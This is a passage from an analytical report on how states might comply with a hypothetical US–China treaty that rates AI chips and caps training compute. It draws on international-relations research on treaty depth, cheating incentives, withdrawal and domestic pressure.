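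### Ambiguity, capacity and cheating

The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity to keep their promises, and the time needed to make changes. They recommended clarifying the rules, sharing information and helping states comply, and considered sanctions mostly a distraction.

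Much of this applies to chip ratings, since two honest governments could interpret the gaps in the MIRI formula differently. A government might also be unaware of what its own chip maker's firmware can do. In both cases, a commission or a technical staff could help without threatening anyone.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that compliance is high largely because most treaties require little. They measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would have done without it. A country with no large data centers can comply perfectly with a limit on them, but that is no evidence of how a country with hundreds would behave. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the penalties must be to deter it. Helfer and Slaughter use this argument to explain why governments gave the WTO a more independent court when they lowered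 trade barriers further.

By this measure the MIRI draft is extremely deep, because it would forbid the training runs on which AI companies compete. A dispute over Chip X could begin as an honest disagreement about wording, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Once both governments saw how much computing power depended on the answer, the loser would have the incentive to cheat that Downs and his colleagues describe. The treaty would then need a clear rule and a penalty larger than the gain from breaking it.

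### Two rivals and one number

The United States and China would rate chips repeatedly, and each would sometimes be the declaring party and sometimes the challenger. This favors compliance under either theory. A standard calculation for repeated dealings shows how much depends on the treaty's expected life. Suppose that obeying a ruling costs a government *L* once, that the treaty is worth *B* to it each year, and that the treaty has a probability *s* of surviving from one year to the next. If defying the ruling would end the treaty, the government should obey when:

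*L* < *sB* + *s*²*B* + *s*³*B* + … = *sB*/(1 − *s*)

If the treaty has a 90 percent chance of surviving each year, a government should accept a loss worth up to nine years of the treaty's benefits. If the chance is 50 percent, it should accept a loss worth at most one year of benefits. During a crisis over Taiwan, a government could therefore disobey a ruling that both governments would obey in calm times, whoever issued it.

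Koremenos recounts an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that when parties expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce but harder to reach, because the parties will live with the first terms for longer. If the rating of Chip X sets the rule for every later firmware cap, both governments will fight harder over it than the chip alone would justify.

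The stakes of a single rating are limited. Even under a national ceiling, either government could afford to lose the few billion dollars' worth of capacity at issue in the Chip X case. A rating is therefore better suited to a binding decision than, for example, the question of whether a state has secretly trained a forbidden model.

States probably also comply more when the two sides have similar power. Posner and Yoo cite a study of trade disputes from 1973 to 1998 by the economist Chad Bown, which found that the complainant's capacity to retaliate affected the outcome more than whether the dispute fell under GATT or WTO procedures. Washington and Beijing can each hurt the other's chip industry or trade. But that leverage would help a challenger with a weak case as much as one with a strong case, so the treaty would still need a credible finding on the strength of the case.

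A treaty can regulate withdrawal more easily than it can prevent it. In 1984 the United States learned that Nicaragua was about to sue it at the International Court of Justice over attacks on Nicaraguan ports. Three days before the filing, the United States announced that it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes in Central America, although it had promised six months' notice of any withdrawal. The court heard the case anyway and ruled against the United States in 1986, but the United States ignored the judgment. A chip treaty could require a notice period longer than any rating case, so that the final rating would at least come out while the treaty still applied. It could also stop a party from leaving the dispute procedure while keeping the treaty's benefits.

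Domestic groups could press a government either to comply with a ruling or to reject it. Helfer and Slaughter argue that a public ruling gives such groups a basis for organizing. If an expert raised the rating of Chip X, its maker and owners would lobby against compliance, while competing chip makers in the same country might favor it. An American administration would also have to deal with Congress and the press. Public pressure would be weaker in China, where the government controls the press and courts. Still, a leader in either country might find it easier to accept a number from an outside engineer than to concede it to a rival. A confidential commission would give domestic groups no ruling to cite, but it would let a government back down quietly.

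None of these studies compares compliance with bodies the rivals control and bodies they don't in the same kind of security dispute. Koremenos's sample includes security treaties, but her figures cover the procedures states write into treaties, not whether states obey the outcomes. The survey of older arbitrations includes 53 between major powers from 1820 to 1979, only four after 1940. The most common subjects in the whole survey were borders, personal claims and ship seizures. A researcher would need about 80 comparable rulings from each kind of body to distinguish a compliance rate of 60 percent from one of 80 percent with the usual statistical confidence. The US–Russian arms control commissions, which handled the disputes most like one over Chip X, had no power to issue binding rulings.
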